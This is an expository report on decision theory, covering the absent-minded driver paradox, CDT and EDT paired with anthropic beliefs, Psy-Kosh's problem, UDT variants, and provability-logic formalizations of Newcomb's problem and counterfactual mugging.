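Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the paradox may arise because "being at the second exit" depends on what the driver did at the first, whereas in Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does. They think committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

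### Holding the other choice fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. The central step of their argument, quoted by Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, is that the driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is. He should expect to act the same way at the other exit, because he will reason the same way there, but choosing differently at this exit can't change what he does at the other.

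To apply this, let him expect to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit whatever he does now. With the same 3/5 belief, his options are worth:

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to abandon the coin. If he expected to continue with probability below 2/3 at the other exit, he would want to continue for certain here, and if he expected a probability above 2/3, he would want to exit. So 2/3 is the only probability of continuing that he can expect of himself and have no reason to change.

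Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the driver faces identical circumstances at the other exit. They ask why he should regard a change of mind at this exit as a single event that tells him nothing about his behaviour at the other. They also imagine that a program sets his probability of continuing at each exit, and that he may either accept its output or replace it with a program that uses a fixed probability from now on. Suppose the program sets 2/3 and he assumes he accepted it at any earlier exit. Keeping it is worth 8/5 to him and replacing it with a program that sets 1/3 is worth 9/5, so he switches. The replacement would govern both this exit and the next, which removes the premise that Aumann and colleagues rely on. A program that sets 4/9 is the only one he would never replace, although Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it is easy to invent a different test that this program fails.

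Schwarz (2008) also objects in *The Absentminded Driver* that a driver who is sure he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit expects 8/5 whatever he does at this one. He has no more reason to toss the 2/3 coin than to do anything else, so it is hard to see how he could be sure of tossing it at the other exit. The method also gives no answer to a driver without a coin, who wants to exit if he expects to continue and to continue if he expects to exit. Aumann and colleagues consider that version uninteresting, while Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in its strongest form.

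Other proposals also restore 2/3. In the same 1997 exchange, Joseph Halpern lets the driver replan only at the first exit, so α = 1. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reviews his plan and confirms it has no reason to rule out being at the second exit. Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two people who share his interests, with chance deciding who drives first. If both must behave alike, their only stable choice is 2/3. But Gilboa's game also has a stable arrangement in which one always exits and the other always continues. This arrangement is worth 2, more than any plan can give the real driver, because he can't tell which of the two he is.

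### Letting the belief follow the choice

A further answer is b ≈ 0.53. The driver again assumes that he will do the same thing at both exits, but he also recognizes that the chance of being at the first exit depends on what he chooses. For each b he considers, he gives probability 1/(1 + b) to the first exit. The value is then

[(4b − 3b²) + b(4 − 3b)] / (1 + b) = (8b − 6b²) / (1 + b)

which is highest at b = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67. The calculation that led to 1/3 held the belief at 3/5 while the driver compared values of b, and this one doesn't.

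Schwarz obtains this figure by applying evidential decision theory. The same formula follows from dividing every trip into two equal periods. When the driver reaches an exit, he can rule out only the case in which it is the second period and he is already on the road to the disastrous area. Someone who models the trip this way can say that seeing an exit gives the driver new information, and that he can consistently prefer 2/3 at the bar and 0.53 on the road.

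But the driver still does worse. The formula averages his payoff over the exits he reaches, whereas V(b) averages it over trips. A trip that ends at home or at the motel reaches two exits, so its payoff counts twice, while a trip to the disastrous area reaches only one. Leaving at the first exit therefore looks less harmful than it is. A driver who uses 0.53 averages about 1.28 a trip instead of 1.33, and at the bar he would give up a little of his payoff to commit to 2/3.

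The same double counting occurs even if he never changes his plan. He values b = 2/3 at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. Adam Grove and Halpern point out that before setting out he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but would refuse it at an exit he had been certain to reach.

### Matching beliefs to decision theories

The driver's 3/5 comes from thirding, a rule named after one answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. There, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. On waking, a thirder gives heads a probability of 1/3, because in the long run a third of awakenings follow heads. A halfer says 1/2, because she knew she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin.

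A halfer driver keeps the probability of each complete trip as it was at the bar, then divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. He gives the first exit a probability of (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2, which is 2/3 when b = 2/3. Schwarz shows that EDT then recommends the best plan. Since each destination is as likely as it was at the bar, the expected payoff of continuing with probability b is still 4b − 3b².

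Halfing doesn't suit an agent who holds the other exit fixed, as CDT does. With c = 2/3 at the other exit and a 2/3 belief in being at the first, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he departs from the plan. He is indifferent only if he expects to continue about 74% of the time. The pairings give these results:

| Theory | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
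| CDT, other exit held fixed | thirder | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT, other exit held fixed | halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT, same choice at both | thirder | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT, same choice at both | halfer | 2/3 | 1.33 |

A bet from Piccione and Rubinstein shows why an agent's beliefs and decision theory should be judged together. A coin determines whether an agent faces the same choice once or twice. Each time, she can accept a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the only occasion and loses $1 if it is one of two. A halfer who considers only the present bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But she loses $2 whenever there are two occasions, so on average she loses 45 cents. A halfer who uses EDT refuses, because she knows that if she accepts now, she accepts both times, and so she counts the full $2 loss.

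### Where the causal repair works and where it stops

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how generally CDT combined with thirding works. The reason it works for the driver doesn't depend on his particular payoffs. If he expects to continue with probability c at the other exit, continuing here beats exiting by (4 − 6c)/(1 + c), and 4 − 6c is the slope of the curve he drew at the bar. Thirding weights each exit by how often he expects to be there, so adding up the effects of changing a single choice at each exit gives the effect of slightly changing the whole rule, up to a scaling factor.

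A policy therefore passes the CDT test exactly when planning-stage value doesn't slope upwards from it in the direction of any action. The best policy always passes, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 for problems in which all the deciders are exact copies. But a policy can pass without being the best, because the slope can also be zero at a local minimum.

Cooper and colleagues apply the method to predictors by having the agent suspect that she is a simulation run by the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, if she gives that a probability of 1/2, under CDT she should take one box, because the $1,000,000 she might cause the predictor to put in box B outweighs the $1,000 she might give up. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, she can suppose that he tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and on tails simulates her once and copies the result. By thirding, she has a 1/3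 chance of being the simulation, and taking one box is better by about $332,667 in expectation.

In their main example, two robbers, Dorothea and her twin Theodora, face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is the probability we get if Theodora simulates Dorothea three times per choice, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite.

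Dorothea then concludes that she is probably one of the six simulations, since only one of the seven Dorotheas is real. Three policies pass the CDT test: never cooperating (worth roughly 2.08), cooperating about 36% of the time (roughly 1.68), and cooperating about 88% of the time (roughly 2.19). The third is the best policy available and the second is the worst. CDT with these beliefs permits the best policy but doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

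A fixed number of simulations can model a correlation only if the formula connecting the two agents is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients, which excludes, for example, a square root. Cooper and colleagues cover other smooth relationships with "generalised generalised thirding", which weights the agent's chance of being a given predictor or twin by how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in hers.

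The method fails if the relationship has a jump, so that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can suddenly change someone else's. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is then a problem whose best policy CDT rejects under any reasonable beliefs about location. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, gives none to situations that can't arise, and thinks her choice makes any such copy more likely to choose the same. They also assume that each random choice is independent of the others.

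There is also a philosophical objection, because the plan these beliefs recover is the best one by EDT's standards, not necessarily by CDT's. If a predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent making plans at any later time would still plan to take both boxes. The modified beliefs would lead her to a choice that CDT wouldn't have recommended in advance.

### Larger problems with forgetting

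Researchers in game theory and computer science now study these pairings in general. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) compare the best plan with two alternatives, EDT with a form of halfing and CDT with thirding. Part of the interest is practical, because the best plan can be hard to compute. The driver only has to maximize a simple function of one unknown, but an agent who forgets several things at several points has to maximize a polynomial in many unknowns, and no efficient general method for that is known. A less ambitious target is a policy from which the value doesn't slope upwards in any direction.

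The same questions arise when there are several players. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach that holds a player's other choices fixed, and shows that every finite game has at least one equilibrium under this approach. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass) instead has players commit to their strategies before the game starts, which is closer to the updateless view. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes both team games and the driver as examples. This fits an old interpretation by Isbell, in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organization whose members share a goal but can't share everything they know.

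### Psy-Kosh's problem

The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh devised a problem in which the indistinguishable occasions belong to different people, so nobody has to forget anything. In a version with ten people, a fair coin determines how many of them are selected to decide, nine on heads and one on tails. Those selected answer yes or no without consulting each other or learning how the coin landed. If they all say yes, a charity gets $1,000 on heads and $100 on tails. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree, it gets nothing. All ten want the charity to get as much as possible.

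Before the toss, a plan to say yes is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should plan to say no and collect $700. But a person who is then selected raises her probability of heads to 0.9, because selection is nine times as likely on heads. If she assumes the others will reason as she does, saying yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Everyone selected reasons the same way and says yes, so the group averages $550 instead of the $700 it planned to collect.

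Halfing can't correct EDT's verdict here, because a member of this group might not have been selected, and no one disputes that she should update when she is. The driver, by contrast, was certain to reach an exit, so one can argue that reaching it gave him no information.

CDT does somewhat better. If she expects the others to say no, her yes would leave the charity with nothing on heads and $100 on tails, an expected value of $10, so she says no. But if she expects the others to say yes, a yes is worth $910 and a no only $70, so she says yes. Both plans are stable, as several were for Dorothea, and CDT doesn't determine which one the group should expect.

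The LessWrong post *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified form of UDT, uses a more extreme version with a million people. The coin has a 1/1000 chance of heads. On heads, everyone must choose between H and T, and the outcome is good only if they all choose H. On tails, one random person chooses, and the outcome is good only if that person chooses T. Anyone asked to choose should be about 99.9% sure of heads, because she had only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked on tails. But if they all act on that belief and choose H, the group succeeds only once in 1000 times, compared with 999 times if they all choose T.

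A single person can't improve the bad plan by switching. If one person in the million chooses T and the rest choose H, the chance of success falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million. More than a thousand people would have to switch before the group did better than if everyone chose H.

One commenter on the post proposes an updateful solution while discussing a related problem by Yudkowsky that uses copies of one person. The commenter argues that someone who decides jointly with others should claim only a share of the responsibility. In the ten-person version, a decider would divide the payoff by nine on heads. A yes is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and a no is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This gives the right answer because dividing by the number of deciders cancels the extra weight that updating gave to heads, which an updateless agent never adds.

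### Two copies that must choose differently

In the driver's problem and Psy-Kosh's problem, the best plan has everyone follow the same rule. In Wei Dai's problem, two copies of an agent have to give different answers. One reads the number 1 and the other reads 2, and they win only if one answers A and the other B. Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, can't ensure that they do this. Suppose each copy gets $10 if they win and nothing otherwise.

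The copy that sees 1 evaluates what would follow if the program returned A or B on input 1. The answer depends on what the program returns on input 2, and the other copy faces the same problem with the inputs swapped, so neither has a reason to favour A over B. If the program breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, both copies pick A and get nothing. If each copy tossed its own fair coin instead, they would get $5 each on average.

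UDT 1.1, the corrected version, compares the four complete mappings from numbers to letters. The two that assign different letters to the two numbers are worth $10 to each copy. They also tie, but this tie does no harm because both copies run the same search in the same order and so choose the same mapping, say "A for 1, B for 2". Each copy looks up its own number only after choosing the mapping. The driver has no number to look up, so he needs a coin and cannot achieve the arrangement worth 2 in Gilboa's game.

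The two copies fail under UDT 1.0 because their positions are symmetrical, but choosing one action at a time can go wrong even without symmetry. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which an agent moves left or right, forgets which, and moves again. Going right both times is best, but an agent who plans to go left both times can't do better by changing either move alone. The worse plan therefore passes a test that checks one move at a time, while comparing complete policies reveals the mistake. FDT has the same weakness if it evaluates single actions, and it can be fixed the same way, by treating the policy as one decision on which all the separate outputs depend.

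The remedy makes the search much larger, since two options and n possible observations give 2ⁿ policies, more than a million when n = 20. The remedy also relies on the copies running the same program. *SUDT* acknowledges that when several policies are equally good and the people involved can't talk to each other, it may be unclear how they should settle on one.

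## Translating the problems into provability logic

Every verdict so far has relied on a judgment by the person doing the calculation. For example, when we say that paying Omega is worth $4,950 to an updateless agent, we assume that Omega's prediction would change with the agent's choice. Provability logic replaces that judgment with a search for proofs. The agent takes an action if it can prove that the action leads to a good enough outcome, and what it can prove depends on how the tester writes down the problem.

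### Peano arithmetic and the box

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "there is a proof of X in PA" into a claim about numbers that we can write in the language of PA. Logicians abbreviate this claim as □X. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true because PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means PA is inconsistent and ¬□⊥ means it is consistent. An implication counts as true whenever its first half is false, which causes problems later.

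Everything PA proves is true, so □X → X is true for every X. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only if it also proves X. For example, if X is ⊥, then □X → X amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA could prove its own consistency only if it also proved a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof of the theorem. Suppose PA proves □X → X.

1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B → X.
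2. If PA proves B, then it proves □B → X. It also proves □B, because PA can verify any proof it contains. So it proves X.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves □B → □X. Together with the starting assumption, this gives □B → X.
4. But □B → X is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, hence □B, hence X.

### Fixed points

Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) keeps the box and the connectives of PA but leaves out the numbers. It adds two axioms to propositional logic, □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y) and □(□X → X) → □X, the second of which is Löb's theorem in symbols. It also has a rule that if GL proves X, it proves □X. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence we can get by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences.

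A fixed point is a sentence that GL proves equivalent to a formula mentioning that same sentence inside a box. For example, Gödel's sentence p satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, so it is true if and only if PA can't prove it. It is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that PA is consistent. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that every such definition has a solution that doesn't mention p, if p occurs only inside boxes. Any two solutions are equivalent, and an algorithm can find one. Without that condition on p, we could write p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution.

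We can find these solutions by hand with a simplified form of GL's possible-worlds models, which has levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □X is true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥. We can work out the truth value of a self-referential sentence one level at a time, because its value at each level depends only on the levels below. If a sentence has no free letters, its value eventually stops changing, and the value it settles on is its actual truth value. GL proves the sentence only if it is true at every level.

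| Definition | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |

The second row gives the answer to Leon Henkin's 1952 question about sentences equivalent to their own provability. By Löb's theorem, all such sentences are provable. All three rows reappear below as agents.

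If a tester can write a decision problem in GL, a computer can work out what the agent does, because an algorithm can determine whether GL proves any given formula. The algorithm's memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. No such algorithm exists for PA. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2023), in *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light*, built a prototype automatic prover for GL inside HOL Light, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

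### An agent and a world made of sentences

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, starts with an offer of chocolate. He wants both the agent and the world to be completely deterministic and completely known to the agent, and he wants the description of the world to contain the description of the agent. His solution is to make each of them a sentence of arithmetic. A is true if the agent says yes, and U is true if it gets chocolate. If the offer is chocolate for saying yes, then

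U ↔ A

A ↔ □(A → U)

The second line is the agent's decision rule. The agent says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. The two sentences refer to each other, but the agent's rule refers to the world only inside the box, so Gödel's methods guarantee that both sentences exist. Replacing U with A gives A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A, so the agent says yes and gets its chocolate.

Now suppose the offer is chocolate for saying no, so that U ↔ ¬A. The implication A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the agent's rule becomes A ↔ □¬A. By the table above, A is equivalent to □⊥. If PA is consistent, A is false, so the agent says no and gets chocolate again.

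Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), describes this in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* as a kind of causality that works where the usual kind doesn't. It makes no sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4, but A still behaves as if it were trying to make U true. Demski objects in a comment that the name "logical causality" suggests an ability to evaluate any mathematical supposition, such as "what if π were 3?", while this method only evaluates suppositions about the agent's own actions.

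In another comment on the post, Fallenstein gives a general definition of a test in these terms. A decision theory is a set of formulas in which the actions and outcomes appear only inside boxes. A decision problem is a set of formulas that give the outcomes in terms of the actions, which may also appear outside boxes. The rules differ because a world can run the agent and respond to what it does, but the agent can't run the world that contains it and has to reason about that world instead. Together, the two sets form a definition to which the fixed-point theorem applies, and the solution is what the agent does.

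### Modal UDT

With more than two outcomes, the agent needs a ranking and an order in which to look for proofs. Modal UDT does the following:

1. Go through the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the possible actions in a fixed order.
3. If PA proves that taking this action implies this outcome, take the action and stop.
4. If the search finishes without finding a proof, take a default action.

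Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies this search to the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. The best outcome for the agent is 3, for defecting on a cooperator. Neither cooperating nor defecting provably leads to it, since the copy does whatever the agent does. The next best is 2, and PA can prove that cooperating leads to that, so the agent cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copy is, because if PA can prove that two programs always give the same output, the agent's proofs will take account of it. In the graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares use for FDT, by contrast, someone must first mark which parts of the world depend on the agent's procedure.

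Written directly for arithmetic, the search needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. Without one, an agent looking for a proof that didn't exist might search forever. Slepnev points out that programs that search only up to a fixed proof length behave almost the same way. In GL, we can compute the answer without an oracle because the whole search is a formula. For one yes-or-no action A and one desired outcome O, it is

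A ↔ □(A → O) ∨ (□(A → ¬O) ∧ ¬□(¬A → O))

The agent acts if acting provably gets it O. It also acts if acting provably fails to get O, unless refraining provably gets it O. The second case arises because, when neither action provably gets O, the agent moves on to the worse outcome and tries the actions in the same order.

### Spurious implications

We can now work through the earlier example of the agent that takes a $5 note instead of a $10 note. Suppose that, instead of searching from the best outcome down, the agent goes through the possible payoffs of each action separately, keeps the first payoff it can prove for each, and then compares them. For the $10 note it happens to test the payoff $0 first. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this agent ends up with $5:

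1. PA proves that taking the $5 note is worth $5.
2. Suppose PA also proves that the agent takes the $5 note. Then PA proves that it doesn't take the $10 note, so it proves "if the agent takes the $10 note, it gets $0".
3. The agent finds that proof before it tests any other payoff for the $10 note. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5 note.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the $5 note, then the agent takes the $5 note".
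5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5 note, and the agent takes it.

Let F mean that the agent takes the $5 note. The agent's rule is then equivalent to F ↔ □F, Henkin's sentence, which is always true. The implication about the $10 note is spurious because PA proves it only when the agent doesn't take that note. The problem is hard because nothing in PA is wrong. The agent's reason for avoiding the $10 note is bad, but it becomes correct once the agent acts on it.

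The argument works only if PA can establish the order in which the agent looks for proofs. Benson-Tilsen proves that such an agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tests for each action. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10 note, the theorem implies that it takes the $5 note exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 note is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5 note. The agent may therefore take the $5 note if it tests $0 first for the $10 note, but it always takes the $10 note if it tests $10 first for that note.

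### Playing chicken

The original remedy was an extra instruction, which Vladimir Nesov thought of. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes an agent that first checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise it looks for a payoff for each action and picks the action with the highest payoff. Users of the instruction call it "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent threatens to make its own axioms prove something false. PA doesn't prove falsehoods, so the agent never has to carry out the threat.

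In Newcomb's problem, for example, PA proves that taking one box gives $1,000,000. If PA also proved that taking one box gives $42, the two claims would together imply that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent's first instruction would then make it take one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. PA therefore proves no other payoff for taking one box, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

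Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with this remedy. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the instruction if it could rewrite itself. The instruction is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. Their version of the problem is conditioning on an action that has probability zero, and immediately taking any such action may only raise its probability to something infinitesimal.

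Modal UDT doesn't need the extra instruction, because searching from the best outcome down has the same effect. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action. Then PA also proves that this action implies the best outcome, because the first half of the implication is false. So the agent stops in the first round of its search, either at this action or at an earlier one that also provably implies the best outcome. Since PA proves only truths, the agent can't take the action that PA has ruled out, so it takes the earlier one and gets the best outcome.

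Slepnev claimed in his post that spurious implications would be unprovable. Fallenstein corrected him in the comments, pointing out that the agent either gets the best outcome on the list or finds no spurious implications. An agent that tests the $10 note first immediately finds the proof it needs. PA can then prove that the agent doesn't take the $5 note, and therefore that taking the $5 note would be worth $10. This implication is spurious but harmless, since the agent already has the $10.

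If the agent tests the $5 note first, it takes that note only if PA proves that doing so gives $10, which would mean PA had proved that the agent takes the $10 note. If T is the statement that the agent takes the $10 note, then T ↔ ¬□T. This is Gödel's sentence, so the agent takes the $10 note if and only if PA is consistent. Under the opposite search order, the result is Henkin's sentence and the agent takes the $5 note.

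Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents in that paper, starting with the best outcome or something even higher is the only search order that works in every problem. But this order protects only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same search to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low, when Low, Med and High are worth 1, 2 and 3. PA proves that the program never outputs Med. If the search tests Med before High, it finds a proof that Med is worth 3 and recommends Med. The program won't act on the recommendation, so no contradiction in PA rules out the mistake. An earlier LessWrong post on proof-searching agents, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, also warns against an agent reasoning this way about another agent.

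An agent can also go wrong if something else controls which proofs it sees. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a spurious proof that a bad action is best, and checking won't help because the proof is valid.

### Newcomb's problem

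Slepnev encodes Newcomb's problem with four sentences. A is true if the agent takes one box, and P is true if the predictor expects it to. B1 is true if the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 is true if it gets the $1,000,000. The problem is then

P ↔ A

B1 ↔ ¬A

B2 ↔ P

The predictor in the first line is always right. Writing P ↔ □A instead would describe a predictor that needs a proof of A, which can change the verdict.

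The agent prefers both prizes to the million alone, the million alone to the thousand alone, and the thousand alone to nothing. It tests one-boxing before two-boxing for each outcome:

- **Both prizes by one-boxing.** This would require A → (B1 ∧ B2). Since B1 is equivalent to ¬A and B2 to A, the two prizes together are impossible, and the implication reduces to ¬A. If PA proved ¬A, the agent would stop here and take one box, making ¬A false. So there is no such proof.
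- **Both prizes by two-boxing.** The implication ¬A → (B1 ∧ B2) reduces to A. If PA proved A, the agent would stop here and take both boxes, making A false. So there is no such proof either.
- **The million alone by one-boxing.** The implication A → (¬B1 ∧ B2) follows directly from the three equations. The agent stops here and takes one box.

The whole search is equivalent to A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A. A is true at level 0, false at level 1, and true at level 2 and above. So A is true, but PA can't prove it. If PA could prove that the agent takes one box, the second step of the search would make it take both. We know that the agent takes one box because we assume that PA proves only truths, an assumption that can't be made within PA. The false value at level 1 has the same effect as the chicken rule, since it prevents PA from ruling out two-boxing. If the agent tests two-boxing first, A becomes equivalent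 to ¬□A, which is Gödel's sentence again, and the agent still takes one box.

Once the tester has ranked the outcomes, the search does not use the sizes of the prizes. If the transparent box held $999,999 instead of $1,000, the ranking and the verdict would be the same.

### Slepnev's driver

Arithmetic has no random numbers, so Slepnev has the absent-minded driver see a fresh coin flip at each junction before continuing or exiting. The driver gets home only if he continues at the first junction and exits at the second, and every other result is equally bad. He can't tell the junctions apart, but he can respond differently to heads and tails.

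The policy therefore takes two sentences. A1 is true if he continues on heads, and A2 is true if he continues on tails. Four more sentences state whether he gets home for each pair of flips, with 1 for heads and 2 for tails:

U11 ↔ ⊥

U12 ↔ A1 ∧ ¬A2

U21 ↔ ¬A1 ∧ A2

U22 ↔ ⊥

If both coins land the same way, he does the same thing twice and can't get home. If the first lands heads and the second tails, he gets home by continuing on heads and exiting on tails. The four policies compare as follows.

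| On heads | On tails | Coin pairs that get him home | Chance of getting home |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue | continue | none | 0 |
| continue | exit | heads, tails | 1/4 |
| exit | continue | tails, heads | 1/4 |
| exit | exit | none | 0 |

Slepnev ranks outcomes by how many of the four U sentences are true. The agent first looks for a policy that provably gets it home for all four pairs, then for exactly three, then two, then one. No policy gets it home for more than one pair, so if PA proved that some policy did, the agent would adopt that policy and PA would have proved something false. The search therefore reaches "exactly one". For the same reason, PA doesn't prove that always continuing gets the agent home for exactly one pair. It does prove this for the next policy, continuing on heads and exiting on tails, because the result follows from the equations.

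Exiting on heads and continuing on tails is just as good, but the agent never reaches it because the order of the search breaks the tie. As in Dai's problem of the two copies, the tie does no harm because both junctions use the same A1 and A2.

If only getting home counts, a driver who continues with probability b gets home with probability b(1 − b). This is highest at b = 1/2, so a fair coin gives him the best possible chance, 1/4. The original payoffs also reward reaching the motel, and with them he needs a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. Continuing only on heads then ranks first, and no other policy is worth more than 1. We could give modal UDT this ranking, with extra sentences for reaching the motel, and it would find the best plan from the bar. But we would have to calculate the expected values ourselves, because the search only compares outcomes we have already ranked.

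### Counterfactual mugging

The following encoding of counterfactual mugging is this report's own. Let A be true if the agent pays when Omega asks. Let H be true if the agent receives the $10,000 on heads, and let T be true if it loses the $100 on tails. Omega predicts perfectly, so

H ↔ A

T ↔ A

H and T describe what happens on each branch, and no sentence represents how the coin landed. The coin's probabilities enter through the ranking, which uses the expected values from before the toss.

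| Outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|
| H and not T | $5,000 |
| H and T | $4,950 |
| neither | $0 |
| T and not H | −$50 |

The agent tests paying before refusing. The best outcome is to receive the prize without being someone who pays, but the equations make that impossible. A proof that either action leads to this outcome would therefore prove that the agent doesn't take that action, yet would also make the agent take it. So PA has no such proof for either action. The next-best outcome is worth $4,950, and the agent pays because A → (H ∧ T) follows directly from the equations.

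This is the same search as in Newcomb's problem, and it reduces to the same formula, A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A. H corresponds to getting the million, and keeping the $100 corresponds to getting the thousand. Once we rank the outcomes as we would before the toss, counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem are logically the same. People who take one box but refuse to pay Omega must object to the ranking, since they have accepted everything else.

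Suppose we rank only what happens on tails, as an updateful agent would after seeing the coin. The two outcomes are keeping the $100 and losing it, and the only relevant equation is T ↔ A. The agent looks for an action that provably keeps the $100. Paying would qualify only if PA proved that the agent doesn't pay. Refusing qualifies because the equation implies ¬A → ¬T. The rule is therefore A ↔ □¬A, the same as for the agent that gets chocolate for saying no. This makes A equivalent to □⊥, so the agent refuses.

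We can also keep the full ranking and break the link between the branches. Suppose Omega based its prediction on something the agent no longer controls, so that H has the same truth value whatever A is. Whether H is true or false, the search then reduces to A ↔ □¬A, and the agent refuses.

| Equations | Outcomes ranked | Formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| H ↔ A, T ↔ A | both branches | A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A | pay |
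| H ↔ A, T ↔ A | tails only | A ↔ □¬A | refuse |
| H fixed, T ↔ A | both branches | A ↔ □¬A | refuse |

The three rows reproduce the informal verdicts of UDT, an updateful agent that reasons with logical counterfactuals, and an updateless CDT agent when Omega works from an old copy of its code. All three use the same algorithm, modal UDT, whose search neither requires nor prevents updating, despite its name. The tester determines whether the agent is updateless by choosing whether to rank the heads branch after the coin has landed tails. The logical counterfactuals come partly from the search, which works out what follows from A, and partly from the equation H ↔ A, which brings the agent's choice into a branch where nobody asks it to choose.

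Modal UDT's payment is therefore weak evidence that a rational agent should pay. Someone who thinks the heads branch stopped mattering once the coin landed will choose the second row, and the same algorithm will then refuse. The translation shows only that the agent pays if we accept both equations and the ranking from before the toss, but we no longer need an intuition about what would have happened if it had refused.

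## Checking that a problem is fair, and what can then be proved

A tester can write a problem's equations so that a favoured theory wins. The predictor who rewards people for choosing alphabetically is obviously unfair, but other problems are harder to judge from the story alone. If we write the problem in GL, we can define fairness exactly, and there is a theorem about how well modal UDT can do on the problems that meet the definition.

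### Problems and theories with slots

The definitions come from Fallenstein. A world is a list of sentences U1, U2 and so on, one for each possible outcome, ranked from best to worst. Equally good outcomes share a sentence. An agent is a list of sentences A1, A2 and so on, one for each action. GL must prove that exactly one sentence in each list is true, so the agent always takes one action and gets one outcome.

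A decision problem, written P(a), is a world with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory, written T(u), is an agent with a slot for a world. As before, u may appear only inside boxes in a theory, while a may appear anywhere in a problem.

To find out what theory T does on problem P, we put each into the other's slot and solve

A ↔ T(P(A))

Every A on the right is inside a box, so by the fixed-point theorem, each theory has exactly one result on each problem. Two testers can still disagree about which formulas describe the story, but if they agree on the formulas, they must get the same result.

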